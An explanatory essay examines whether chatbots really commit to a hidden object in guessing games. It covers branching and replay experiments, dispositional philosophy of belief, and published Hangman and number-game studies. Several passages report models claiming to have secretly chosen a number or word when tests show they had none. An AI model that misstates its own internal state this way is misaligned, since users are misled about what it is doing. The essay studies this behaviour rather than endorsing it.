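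A total of exactly 1 doesn't prove that the chatbot chose anything. A chatbot could instead decide as it goes. Asked whether the fruit is an apple, it would say yes with a probability of 0.5. After a "no", only the pear (0.3) and the plum (0.2) remain, so it would say yes to the pear with a probability of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The chance of a "no" followed by a "yes" is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as for a chatbot that picked a fruit at the start with those probabilities. The same calculation works for any list of questions, so no number of yes-or-no answers can distinguish the two chatbots.

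The tester can learn more by copying the conversation later, after "Ready". These copies share the same text and cached activations, so a choice held in either would be the same fruit in every copy. If the answers still split 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chatbot is either deciding as it goes or reporting its choice very unreliably.

### Replaying a conversation at temperature zero

In *There is No One There* (2026), a LessWrong post, Peter Kuhn tried the replay on real models, using an experiment devised by his colleague Gunnar Zarncke. He used the game with a number between 1 and 100 and set the temperature to zero so that he could return to the same point and see how the model would have answered a different question.

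Kuhn shows two conversations with a Mistral model. They are identical up to and including the model's announcement that it has secretly chosen a whole number, but the first questions after that differ. In one conversation the model says that its number is greater than fifty, and in the other that it is fifty or less. Kuhn reports the same result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He concludes that the announcement didn't describe anything inside the model and that the model was playing the part of someone who has thought of a number.

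Two models and a handful of conversations can't show how common this is, or whether different instructions would prevent it. But the claim that a model has a fixed object covers every line of questioning, so one contradictory pair, if sound, refutes it for that model at that point in that game. Several commenters on the post doubted that the pair was sound.

One person pointed out that commercial services are not fully deterministic at temperature zero, because rounding varies with batch size, as Thinking Machines found. Someone replied that a simple script had confirmed that Mistral repeated its answers. In any case, rounding matters only when the model's top options are nearly tied, and a model that had settled on 73 shouldn't be nearly undecided about whether its number is greater than 50.

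The same commenter objected that these models aren't meant to run at temperature zero, since developers train them at a temperature of 1, and suggested using a fixed seed at that temperature instead. Zarncke thought neither temperature zero nor a fixed seed was necessary if one samples many answers and compares the distributions. This seems right, and it also fixes a weakness in the original experiment. A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.51 whether the question is "Is it greater than fifty?" or "Is it fifty or less?" Greedy decoding would then contradict itself by answering "yes" to both, although the two probabilities add up to 1.02, almost exactly the 1 that a random choice made beforehand would give. So the replay is good evidence against a fixed number, but little evidence about the weaker condition. Sampling would also let testers include the newer models whose users can't set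 the temperature.

Another commenter argued that the set-up removes the model's only source of randomness, the draw of a token, so the model may have failed to pick a number at random rather than failed to hold one. This objection seems less damaging, because the instruction was to choose a number, and a model that chose 37 every time would have followed it and passed the test.

The same person raised a more interesting possibility about where in the network a number might be. Each layer of a transformer can use only what the same layer computed for earlier tokens or what lower layers have passed up. If a number first appeared in a late layer while the model was processing "Ready", few layers would be left to work out whether it was greater than fifty. Such a model might name its number consistently when asked for it outright and still get the yes-or-no questions wrong. A tester could check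 for a consistent number by going back to "Ready" and asking for it in several different wordings, since at temperature zero the same wording would produce the same answer whether or not the model had already chosen a number.

Others thought the model might not have tried, and that a more encouraging prompt or a fuller explanation of the task might get a better result. Kuhn accepts that a reasoning model would pass by writing its number in hidden text, though he calls this cheating. For the twenty-questions argument, this hidden number is the stored commitment that Shanahan and colleagues had already set aside.

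Kuhn wanted to cast doubt on chatbots' reports of conscious experience. Zarncke no longer thinks the experiment reveals much about that. He offers one reading in which a model can hold several consistent answers at once and commit to one only when the constraints force it to.

### How an object becomes fixed partway through

Zarncke's reading fits the formal definition well, because the definition applies to a particular point in a game. A chatbot can have no fixed object at "Ready" and acquire one later. In the animal game, a first answer of "yes" to "Does it live in water?" leaves only the trout. If the chatbot stays consistent, the trout will fit all its later answers, and a tester who copied the conversation after that first answer would find the same animal in every copy.

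If the guesser asks about fur first, the chatbot's "yes" leaves only the cat and the dog. The animal will be a mammal however the questioning continues, but its species remains open until another question, perhaps about barking, separates the two. So a chatbot can be committed to a property before it is committed to an object.

In the number game, a guesser who halves the range each time needs at most seven questions to get from a hundred numbers to one. The number may become fixed sooner. Suppose the answers so far leave 71, 73 and 77, but the network is so strongly biased toward 73 that it would answer any further question as though that were the number. For practical purposes 73 is fixed, although a guesser couldn't know it from the conversation.

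The choice of object can also stay open until the end of the game. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,048,576 objects, and only if every question splits the remaining ones evenly, which real questions rarely do. If the piano, the violin and the guitar are all still possible at the end, and the network's probability is spread among them, no object is fixed until the chatbot names one. Shanahan and colleagues described this situation, and greedy decoding doesn't prevent it.

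## The dispositional objection: commitment without a stored word

The condition for a fixed object concerns only questions and answers. A chatbot meets it if one object fits everything the chatbot would say from some point on, whether or not the object's name is stored inside it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds allowed that a hidden note would give a chatbot a lasting object. The dispositional objection is that a chatbot doesn't need the note. On this view, being committed to an apple is the same as being disposed to answer as if about an apple, and a chatbot can have that disposition without storing the word, much as a glass can be fragile without containing any record of its fragility.

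### Dispositions, beliefs and quasi-beliefs

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Sugar tends to dissolve in water, and a thin glass tends to break when struck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing's actual behaviour never seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. A glass can be fragile for a century while sitting untouched in a cupboard.

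In 1949, Gilbert Ryle treated belief and many other states of mind as dispositions. Somebody who believes that the shop closes at six will hurry at a quarter to, tell a neighbour not to bother at seven, and wonder why the lights are on at eight. On a Rylean account, the belief consists in being prone to do such things, and no sentence about the shop has to run through the person's head. Philosophers call such a disposition multi-track because it has many triggers and many responses. Commitment to an apple in twenty questions would be multi-track too, covering a "yes" to "Can you eat it?", a "no" to "Does it have strings?" and the word "apple" when the guesser gives up.

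Schwitzgebel gives a more recent version in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. Besides outward behaviour, he counts cognitive dispositions, such as drawing further conclusions from the belief, and phenomenal ones, which concern conscious experience, such as feeling surprised when the belief turns out false. He thinks the account deals well with in-between cases, where it is not quite right to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that these improvements fail. But dispositionalists start from a widely shared view, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, that only a few of the many things an adult believes can be at the front of the mind at once.

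To avoid a separate argument about whether chatbots have beliefs, the philosopher David Chalmers credits them with quasi-beliefs in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system quasi-believes something if an appropriate scheme for interpreting its behaviour would describe it as believing that thing. Interpretivists, also called interpretationists, hold that belief is nothing more than this. Chalmers borrows their definition but leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. In his terms, the objector claims that a chatbot can quasi-believe that its object is an apple.

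### Two networks with nothing written down

The clearest case for the objection is an imaginary network trained to play every game as if the object were an apple. When a guesser asks whether the object has strings, this constant-object network assigns "no" a probability of almost 1. It answers "yes" to "Does it grow on trees?" and "an apple" at the reveal. It has no hidden notes, and its replies never mention apples before a guesser does.

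If a tester copied the conversation at "Ready" a thousand times and asked each copy a different question, every answer would be consistent with "apple." The tester could also regenerate the reveal many times and would always get "apple." The network's weights, which were in place before the conversation began, produce this consistency.

Nobody would play this network twice, so suppose a different one counts the letters in the user's first message and divides by four. A remainder of 0 gives an apple, 1 a pear, 2 a plum and 3 a cherry. "Let's play" has 8 letters, so the fruit is an apple. "Think of a fruit" has 13, which gives a pear. Adding "please" to that message brings the count to 19 and gives a cherry.

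The first message stays in the context, so this first-message network can work out the same fruit each time it answers, without ever writing it down. All copies of a conversation made after the first message therefore share one fruit, and the network passes the branching test from that point on, even though different games have different fruits. A real chatbot probably wouldn't count letters, but it might lean towards different objects after different openings, and a strong enough lean would have the same effect.

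Such a network could even pick its fruit at random. Suppose the software samples the chatbot's opening reply from four equally likely phrasings, among them "Ready, ask away" and "Go ahead", and the network derives the fruit from the phrasing. Two users who send identical messages may get different fruits, and each fruit stays fixed for the whole game. It is debatable whether this is a stored commitment. "Go ahead" is visible text that determines the fruit, as a coded note would, and Shanahan and colleagues allowed for coded text in their footnote. But the phrase is a code only because the network's weights link it to a fruit, so in a case like this one, there is no difference between a code and a habit of following certain phrasings with certain fruits.

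### Text, cached activations and weights

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, explains that a glass breaks because of both the blow and some property of the glass, which he calls the causal basis of its fragility. A chatbot's disposition to give answers that fit an apple also needs a causal basis, and there are three candidates. An experimenter could distinguish them by varying one at a time.

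| Causal basis | Example | What would change the object |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A hidden note that reads "apple" | Editing the note |
| Cached activations | Values computed at "Ready" that favour apples | Editing those values while leaving the text as it is |
| Weights | The constant-object network | Retraining the network |

Another test is to give the conversation to a different model. A model that can read the hidden note will continue the game with the apple. A conversation from the constant-object network contains no such note, so another model might finish the game with a pear.

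Cached activations are the least independent of the three, because the text and the weights determine them. The first-message network can involve all three. The message determines the fruit by a rule in the weights, and the cached activations may hold the result, in which case the network doesn't have to repeat the count for later answers.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how researchers test whether a state inside a network represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, so researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the information from the activations. The network must also use the information, so they alter the state and see whether the behaviour changes to match. With the first-message network, researchers could train a probe to tell apple games from pear games, then replace the apple pattern with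 the pear pattern and check whether the answers changed to fit a pear.

A probe can't be trained to detect the object in the constant-object network, because there are no pear games to compare with the apple games. The network's answers are perfectly reliable, yet a standard method of looking for a represented object would find nothing. Failing to find an object in a chatbot's activations is therefore weak evidence that it has no fixed object, at least if its objects hardly vary.

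The first-message network also raises the question of what has the disposition. Lewis holds that dispositions are intrinsic, so two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same ones. But a single set of weights can be playing an apple game with one user and a pear game with another. The thing committed to the apple must therefore be the weights together with one conversation, not the weights alone. This fits Chalmers's view that chatbot users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the thread of their conversation.

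In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) doubts that these threads hold together. A company could in principle switch between two models at every token, and he would still expect coherent text. In the game, an object recorded in a hidden note would survive the switching, but a commitment based in one model's weights probably would not.

### What the impossibility theorem excludes

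A theorem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) seems to rule out both imaginary networks. The paper studies games in which a chatbot has to keep a secret and answer questions about it, and concludes that a chatbot that sees only the public conversation cannot both leave its secret open and answer consistently.

In their definitions, *H*<sub>t−1</sub> is the conversation before round *t*, *x*<sub>t</sub> is the user's next message, *y*<sub>t</sub> is the reply, and *D* is the set of possible secrets.

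- A **public-only chat agent** has replies that depend on nothing but the public conversation: *y*<sub>t</sub> ~ π(· | *H*<sub>t−1</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>), where π is the agent's policy, the rule that gives each possible reply its probability.
- In a **private state interactive task**, the agent privately chooses a secret *s* from *D* at the start. In each round, the rules of the game give one correct reply, *R*(*s*, *H*<sub>t−1</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>).
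- An agent has **hidden-state consistency** if there is some fixed secret *s* in *D* for which its reply in every round is the correct one.
- An agent has **public underdetermination** if, until the rules single out *s*, at least one other secret in *D* is compatible with the conversation.

According to the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both of the last two properties. With fruit in place of the symbols, the proof goes like this:

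1. Suppose the conversation so far is compatible with an apple and with a pear.
2. Some question has different correct answers for the two, such as "Is it a pear?"
3. If the secret is the apple, the agent must say no. If the secret is the pear, it must say yes.
4. The conversation is the same in both cases, so a public-only agent has the same probability of saying yes in both.
5. No probability can make "no" certain and "yes" certain, so the agent must fail for at least one of the two secrets.

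The reasoning is valid, but it proves a weaker claim than the theorem. The constant-object network is a public-only agent, since its weights never change and its replies depend only on the conversation. It has hidden-state consistency, because every reply is correct for an apple. It also has public underdetermination, because the pear and the plum are still possible after the guesser learns that the object is a fruit and grows on trees. So the network has both properties, which are incompatible according to the theorem.

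The gap in the proof is at the step about what the agent must do if the secret is the pear, a case that never arises for the constant-object network. The proof shows that no single policy would be right whichever secret the agent had been given, but the definition of consistency requires much less than that.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof excludes | ∃π ∀*s*: π always replies correctly for *s* | One policy is right for every secret that is still possible. |
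| What the definition requires | ∃π ∃*s*: π always replies correctly for *s* | One policy is right for at least one secret. |

Both claims appear in the revised version of the paper, which cites work from as late as May 2026. The definition requires correct replies for "some fixed secret", and the proof concludes that consistency must fail "for some secret". These are compatible, because an agent that fails for the pear can still succeed for the apple. According to the proof, an agent can be consistent only by revealing information about its secret in the conversation, but the constant-object network has that information in its weights.

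The theorem holds with an extra assumption. Suppose an umpire tosses a coin to choose between an apple and a pear and shows the result to the chatbot in a hidden message, which the software deletes before the first question. The guesser then asks, "Is it a pear?" If the chatbot says yes with probability *r*, its chance of being right is ½*r* + ½(1 − *r*), which is ½ whatever *r* is. Training cannot improve on that, because neither the weights nor the conversation contains the result of the toss.

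Some real chatbots are in roughly this position. Baldelli and colleagues note that a reasoning model can pick a word in its hidden text, but standard chat interfaces discard this text between turns, so the model's later answers have to match a word it can no longer read. If the pick were heavily biased, the model could often match it anyway. For example, if it had a 90% chance of picking an apple and always answered as if it had, its answers would fit the pick in 90% of games. The researchers found that the words their models revealed clustered on a few choices, and they note that greedy decoding with a fixed prompt would produce the same secret every time. That would settle the word revealed at the end, but not the earlier answers.

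A defender of the theorem could say that a network with a built-in apple hasn't privately chosen anything, and the definition of the task requires a private choice. The theorem holds if a private choice is one that could have gone differently with the same weights and conversation. But it then depends on how the agent got its secret, whereas the definition of consistency concerns only replies. The first-message network would also fail this requirement, even though its fruit changes from game to game.

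The defender could also say that the apple is a poor secret, because anyone who had the weights or had played before could work it out. That's fair, but the definition of an open secret compares the conversation with the rules of the game, and the rules don't mention weights. If a secret had to stay hidden from someone who knew the weights, no public-only agent with greedy decoding could have one, because that person could run the game ahead to the reveal.

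So the theorem doesn't exclude dispositional commitment. But today's chatbots may not have any, since ordinary ones usually contradicted themselves in the same paper's Hangman experiments.

### Would any pattern of answers count?

Chalmers concedes that quasi-beliefs "are cheap". For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map behaves as if it believes the flat has a certain shape and wants to cross all of it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) raises the possibility that some versions of interpretationism would attribute beliefs and desires to thermometers, and DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretivism over-ascribes mental states to artificial systems. In twenty questions, the worry is that some object will fit the chatbot's answers whatever they are, so every chatbot would count as committed.

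The worry is justified for one short game. Three yes-or-no answers can form only eight patterns, and most of those patterns probably fit at least one of a hundred household objects. A chatbot that can read its earlier answers can also stay consistent with them fairly easily.

The branching test is much harder to pass by accident, because the copies can't read one another's answers. Suppose a tester makes twenty copies at "Ready" and asks each a different yes-or-no question. The answers can form 1,048,576 patterns, and a hundred candidate objects can fit at most a hundred of them. A chatbot that answered at random would match one of the objects less than once in ten thousand attempts. One that always gave the most common answer would do better, since its answers might happen to describe a cup. The tester should therefore also ask "Is it a cup?", because such a chatbot would say no and contradict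 its other answers.

The worry returns if we allow strange enough objects. The chatbot in the earlier animal example answered as if its object were a trout if the guesser first asked about water, and a cat if the guesser first asked about fur. Let a "trat" be an animal that is a trout in conversations that start with water and a cat in conversations that start with fur. A trat fits all of that chatbot's answers. With enough invented objects like this, every chatbot whose answers are determined and consistent within each game would have a fixed object.

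Dispositionalists need a reason to exclude trats, and a good one is that whether a trat has fur, unlike whether an animal does, depends on what someone has asked about it. A tester can also write down the list of candidate objects before seeing any answers.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, propose a more general filter, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a thing has mental states only if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour more efficiently than a lower-level description does. "It answers as if about an apple" is a short description that predicts the constant-object network's reply to any list of questions. "It answers as if about a trat" doesn't make prediction more efficient, because defining a trat requires first finding out what the chatbot says after each opening. Lederman and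 Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give a similar reason why interpretationists credit people, but not apples, with beliefs.

The filter still lets in some unlikely candidates. Millière and Buckner discuss Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a giant table. A Blockhead whose replies always fit an apple would pass every branching test, but some philosophers would deny that it was committed to anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the view that a real belief needs an internal structure that reflects its content, such as a sentence in a language of thought.

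A dispositionalist can accept that the Blockhead has a fixed object. Having a fixed object was never supposed to prove that a chatbot has a mind, and a guesser who wants a fair game would get one. But commitment in this sense can't support any larger conclusion about what the chatbot is like inside.

Congdon also objects that quasi-beliefs are too easy to lose. They flip as soon as a user tells the chatbot to play a villain, and he thinks a state that one prompt can reverse is more like a prediction about the context than a psychological state. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* likewise describes models' beliefs as less stable and far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistency, and that a chatbot can lack quasi-beliefs where it is inconsistent.

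*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence of such a core. It reports that highly capable models are coherent enough for attributed beliefs to predict their behaviour well, which was not always true of early models. But the tests were single decisions. Twenty questions takes many turns and requires the chatbot to supply the object itself, so it could easily fall outside the core.

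### Questions that change the answer

Suppose a chatbot would answer nearly every question as if about an apple, but would say yes to "Is it a plum?" On the simplest account of dispositions, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. On this account, the chatbot is not disposed to answer the plum question as if about an apple. A single wrong answer is also enough to fail the condition for a fixed object.

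Many philosophers have given up the simple account, though some still defend it. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who protects a fragile glass. If anything strikes the glass, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it tough. The glass would not break if struck, yet it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses, and Lewis concludes that it is fragile until it is struck. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if testing it would make it disappear.

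A glass wrapped in packing material, by contrast, stays fragile when struck, but the packing masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking. A dispositionalist who wants to maintain that the chatbot was committed to the apple could therefore say that the question about the plum removed the chatbot's disposition, or that something masked it.

It is hard to remove the causal basis of a disposition in an ordinary chatbot. On Lewis's revised account, what a thing is disposed to do depends on what it would do if it kept that basis long enough to respond. The weights don't change when the guesser asks about a plum, and the earlier text is still in the context. The cached activations for that text don't change either, because the network computes each token's values from that token and the ones before it. Any basis for a disposition toward the apple at "Ready" is therefore still there when the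 question arrives. If the chatbot says yes to the plum anyway, and nothing is masking the disposition, the revised account leads to the same conclusion as the simple one.

Some commercial systems contain real finks. Congdon notes that some versions of GPT-5 route each message to one of several internal models according to the message's properties. If the first model's weights favoured an apple and a hard question sent the conversation to a second model that favoured a pear, the question would have removed the basis for the apple. Deleting hidden reasoning can have the same effect. Baldelli and colleagues saw Gemini 3 settle on "GALAXY" in its reasoning and then answer the next question as if the word were "JUNGLE". If the software deletes the reasoning only when the next question arrives, the disposition to answer for "GALAXY" was finkish. If it deletes the reasoning as soon as the reply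 is finished, the disposition was gone before anyone tested it.

Masks are a more promising excuse. A network might be disposed towards an apple but also have a habit of agreeing with whatever the user suggests. When the guesser asks "Is it a plum?", the habit masks the disposition and the network says yes. A tester can check this by going back to the same point and using wordings that don't invite agreement, such as "Which fruit is it?" or "Is it a plum or something else?" If nearly all of them produce the apple, the mask is a reasonable explanation. If they produce a mixture of fruits, there was probably no disposition to mask.

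According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman hold that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases. This account suits this kind of test. A chatbot that gave answers that fit an apple under 97 of 100 wordings would be more strongly disposed to do so than one that managed 60. It is hard to decide which cases to count and how much weight to give each, but a tester can at least choose the wordings in advance. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applies a similar standard to personality tests for chatbots, under which a measured disposition describes a model only if it recurs across different items, framings and tasks.

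Without some restriction of this kind, every wrong answer could be excused as the result of a mask. The claim "it would answer for an apple unless something masked the disposition" would then be true of any chatbot, and would stay true if any other fruit replaced the apple.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a mask can be part of the thing whose disposition it masks. A chatbot's habit of agreeing is in the same weights as its lean towards apples. The philosopher Sungho Choi would deny that such a network is disposed to answer for an apple when the guesser suggests a plum, while Lewis allows that one thing can have opposite dispositions at once. Lewis also suspects that disputes about masks may only be about how to describe the same facts, and for chatbots this seems right. We can say that the chatbot is disposed to answer for an apple except when the question invites agreement. Leading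 questions will spoil the game whether or not we describe it this way.

A thing can also seem to have a disposition that it lacks. In an example Lewis uses, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks, but few people would call it fragile. Similarly, when a tester reuses the sampler's random noise, the sampler may cause a chatbot to repeat an object that nothing in its network favours.

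### Choosing, reporting and revising

Even a steady, unmasked disposition may not amount to a choice. The constant-object network's engineers chose its apple months before the game, and the network itself no more chose it than a glass chose to be fragile.

A dispositionalist can concede this and still object to the twenty-questions argument, because having an object is different from choosing one. The constant-object network is a counterexample if Shanahan and colleagues meant that a chatbot without a note has no object for its answers to be about, but not if they meant only that the chatbot doesn't choose an object at "Ready". The first-message network comes closer to choosing, since it has a fruit only after the user's message.

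Another doubt is whether the chatbot can report its commitment. Baldelli and colleagues interrupted games of Hangman with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to ask whether the secret word was written anywhere the chatbot could see. All three answered no. GPT-5.1 added that it had no hidden place for storing a word and that its claim to be thinking of one had been role-play.

These admissions are weak evidence against a disposition. The researchers asked about written words, and they asked the chatbots to admit that they didn't "have" the word if they couldn't see it. The constant-object network could truthfully answer that it had no stored word and then keep answering as if the object were an apple. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's claim that it has a word in mind shows very little.

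The network's inability to revise seems more damaging. A person who has thought of a pear can switch to a plum, but the constant-object network cannot switch from its apple. Millière and Buckner describe demanding accounts of reasoning on which a thinker actively changes her mind in light of other attitudes she treats as reasons. If choosing requires anything like that, a fixed tendency is not a choice.

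But that inability is specific to that network, not common to all dispositions. Suppose we add a rule to the first-message network so that, whenever the user asks for a new object, it counts the letters in that request instead. In a game that began with "Think of a fruit", the object is a pear. If the user later writes "Choose another fruit", which has 18 letters, the remainder is 2, and from then on the network answers as if the object is a plum. The network has changed its object on request, although the fruit's name still isn't written anywhere.

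This network would not change its object for a reason of its own, for instance because the guesser had evidently never heard of plums. A dispositionalist can count the tendency to change objects for such reasons as part of choosing, along with the tendencies to correct a slip and to give the same object however the guesser words the question. A chatbot could have some of these tendencies and lack others. It might also lack every disposition that involves conscious feeling. *AI Wellbeing* notes that on Schwitzgebel's view such a system could still be a borderline believer if its other dispositions were right. A chatbot that keeps to its apple but can't reconsider it would similarly be an in-between case of commitment.

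## What branching experiments have found

The constant-object and first-message networks are imaginary, and they show only that a chatbot could be committed to an object without a note. Researchers have used branching tests to find out whether real chatbots are. Most of the models fail, but some of the failures are weak evidence about whether the model had an object.

### Ten questions about one number

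Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran a very simple version on 17 models. The user tells the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, the model replies that it has, and the user asks whether the number is 1. In other copies of the conversation, the user asks about 2, 3 and so on. The researchers asked each question 200 times at a temperature of 1 and added up the ten "yes" rates. As with the three fruits, the total should be 1 if every copy held one number and answered truthfully.

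| Model | Sum of the ten "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |
| o4-Mini | 0.030 |
| o3-Mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

Seven of the 17 models never answered yes in 2,000 conversations each, and another four had totals below 0.05. Huang and colleagues think these models were judging how likely a guess was to be right. Any one guess has a one in ten chance, so "no" is always more likely to be correct.

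The test is stricter than the total suggests because the researchers wrote the reply "I've thought of an integer" themselves and pasted it into every conversation, so the model made no random draws before the question. All 2,000 conversations therefore shared the same cached activations, and any choice stored in them would be the same number every time. If the model had made such a choice, it should say yes to that number almost always and to the other nine almost never.

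Fourteen of the models can't have done this, because their ten rates add up to less than 0.7. GPT-4o didn't do it either, although its total is close to 1. It said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The totals don't show whether the two remaining models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, did it.

When the researchers lowered GPT-4o's temperature to 0.1, it said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials, to 6 in 8.5%, and almost never to any other number. An objector could cite this result because it is close to a fixed number, at least for questions of the form "Is it 7?" But the researchers also varied the range at a temperature of 1. With numbers from 1 to 3, the yes rates added up to 2.18, so the model said yes nearly three times in four. The total was 2.025 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. It should be about 1 in every range, so the 1.085 looks like a coincidence.

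The pasted reply also puts reasoning models at a disadvantage. DeepSeek-R1 normally writes hidden text before it answers, and it could have picked a number there. In this experiment, the reply announcing the choice was supplied without any reasoning, so R1 could only invent a number after receiving the question. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't close the gap, but their experiment didn't test reasoning at the point where it could have helped.

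### Contradictions by a model that knew the object

In a longer game, a tester can look for contradictions instead of adding up rates. Huang and colleagues listed 60 objects ranked by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. They had models think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A model failed a game when its answers ruled out every object on the list. GPT-4o Mini failed all 200 of its games, and GPT-4o failed 173.

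When the researchers ran the game again and told GPT-4o at every step what its object was, it still contradicted itself in 158 games. The earlier result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that GPT-4o had no object in mind.

| What GPT-4o was given | Games with a contradiction, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 173 |
| The rankings | 194 |
| The object | 158 |
| The object and the rankings | 145 |

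GPT-4o was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to contradict itself when it had to supply the object as when it was given one. A contradiction in this game is almost no evidence about whether the model had an object.

The length of the game partly explains the failures. If errors were spread evenly, GPT-4o's failure rate when it knew its object would require only one error that causes a contradiction in about 160 questions. Without the object, the rate would be about one in 125. In a twenty-question game, those rates would produce contradictions in about 12% and 15% of games. Huang and colleagues take the experiment to confirm that the main bottleneck is keeping a hidden object in mind, but their figures suggest that most of the failures have another cause, perhaps the difficulty of making hundreds of comparisons in one long conversation.

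Consistency can also mislead. In a third experiment, the researchers adapted a magician's trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, repeat the sequence, move some around, set one aside and discard the rest until a single number remains. The user then asks for the last number and the one set aside, which the steps guarantee are equal. Most models without hidden reasoning gave matching numbers in under 6% of trials, although Llama 3.1 405B did so in 26%. DeepSeek-R1 gave matching numbers in all 150 trials.

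Here too the researchers had written every reply before the last one. R1 wrote nothing until the end, so it can't have picked four numbers at the start and written them down. It presumably got its perfect score by picking them when the user asked for the result, then working through the whole trick in its hidden text.

### Hangman and diagnosis

Baldelli and colleagues avoided very long games by branching early. In their Hangman test, the chatbot is asked to think of a word, and a simple program guesses letters. After four turns, the software copies the conversation. In one copy, it asks the chatbot to reveal its word, and in each of five others, it asks whether the word is a particular candidate. One of the five candidates is the revealed word, and the other four fit everything the chatbot has said. The chatbot passes if it says yes to the revealed word and no to the other four.

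In the second test the chatbot plays a patient with a hidden illness, and the program asks about symptoms as a medical student might. The candidates are illnesses that fit the answers so far. The researchers ran 50 games for each combination of model, task and type of memory, at a temperature of 0.3.

Suppose the board shows a six-letter pattern with "a" in third place, and the chatbot reveals "planet". It can fail in four ways.

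| Failure | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Writes "planet" in the visible conversation before anyone asks for it |
| Over-confirmation | Says yes to "planet" and also to "crayon" |
| State substitution | Says no to "planet" and yes to "crayon" |
| All denial | Says no to all five candidates |

Leakage is a failure to keep a secret, and a chatbot that has written "planet" where it can read the word has a stored commitment. The other three failures are better evidence against a fixed word, to varying degrees. Over-confirmation could come from a habit of agreeing with the user, which would mask a real disposition. State substitution is harder to reconcile with a fixed word, because the chatbot rejects the word it names in another copy of the conversation and accepts a different one.

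Models differed in how they failed. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, mostly denied everything. The larger GPT-OSS 120B did the same in the diagnosis game but often said yes to several words in Hangman. Qwen3 32B tended to reveal its illness.

The next table shows the percentage of games each model passed under three conditions. In the first, ordinary chat, the software deletes any hidden reasoning after each turn. In the second, it keeps the reasoning, and in the third, it has the model update a short private notebook after every turn.

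| Task and memory | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, ordinary chat | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, notebook | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, ordinary chat | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, notebook | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

The Hangman scores in ordinary chat are about what chance would produce. A chatbot that randomly said yes to each candidate one time in five would pass with probability 0.2 × 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 8%, and no other rate of saying yes at random does better. That would give about four passes in 50 games, and the four models passed between one and six.

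Keeping the reasoning raises the Hangman scores to between 82% and 98%, so these models can play the game when they can look up their word. However, the retained reasoning takes up about ten times as much text as the notebook. The diagnosis scores are harder to interpret. Qwen3 32B passes only 16% of those games even with its reasoning kept, but its leaks make that score a poor measure of commitment.

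GPT-OSS 120B's 26% in the diagnosis game is the most interesting result for a dispositionalist. The model had no record of its illness, yet it passed 13 times, where chance would give about four. Its score rose to 50% with Mem0, a commercial memory system that saves facts from the visible conversation and so should not have recorded the illness either. A likely explanation is that the model leans towards one illness. Baldelli and colleagues counted the illnesses that models revealed and found that GPT-OSS 120B strongly favoured sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease. That would make it a weak, unreliable version of the constant-object network.

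But a model can have a favourite answer and still fail. In Hangman, the same model revealed "planet" more often than any other word and varied its choices less than any other model, yet it passed only 12% of games. It evidently said yes to other words too, despite favouring "planet" when asked for the word.

The results also depend little on when the software makes the copies. The researchers repeated the Hangman test on GPT-OSS 120B, branching after two, four, six or eight turns. The model passed between 8% and 18% of games in ordinary chat, and between 96% and 98% with the notebook. So there is no sign that the word becomes fixed during the first eight guesses, though in principle it could.

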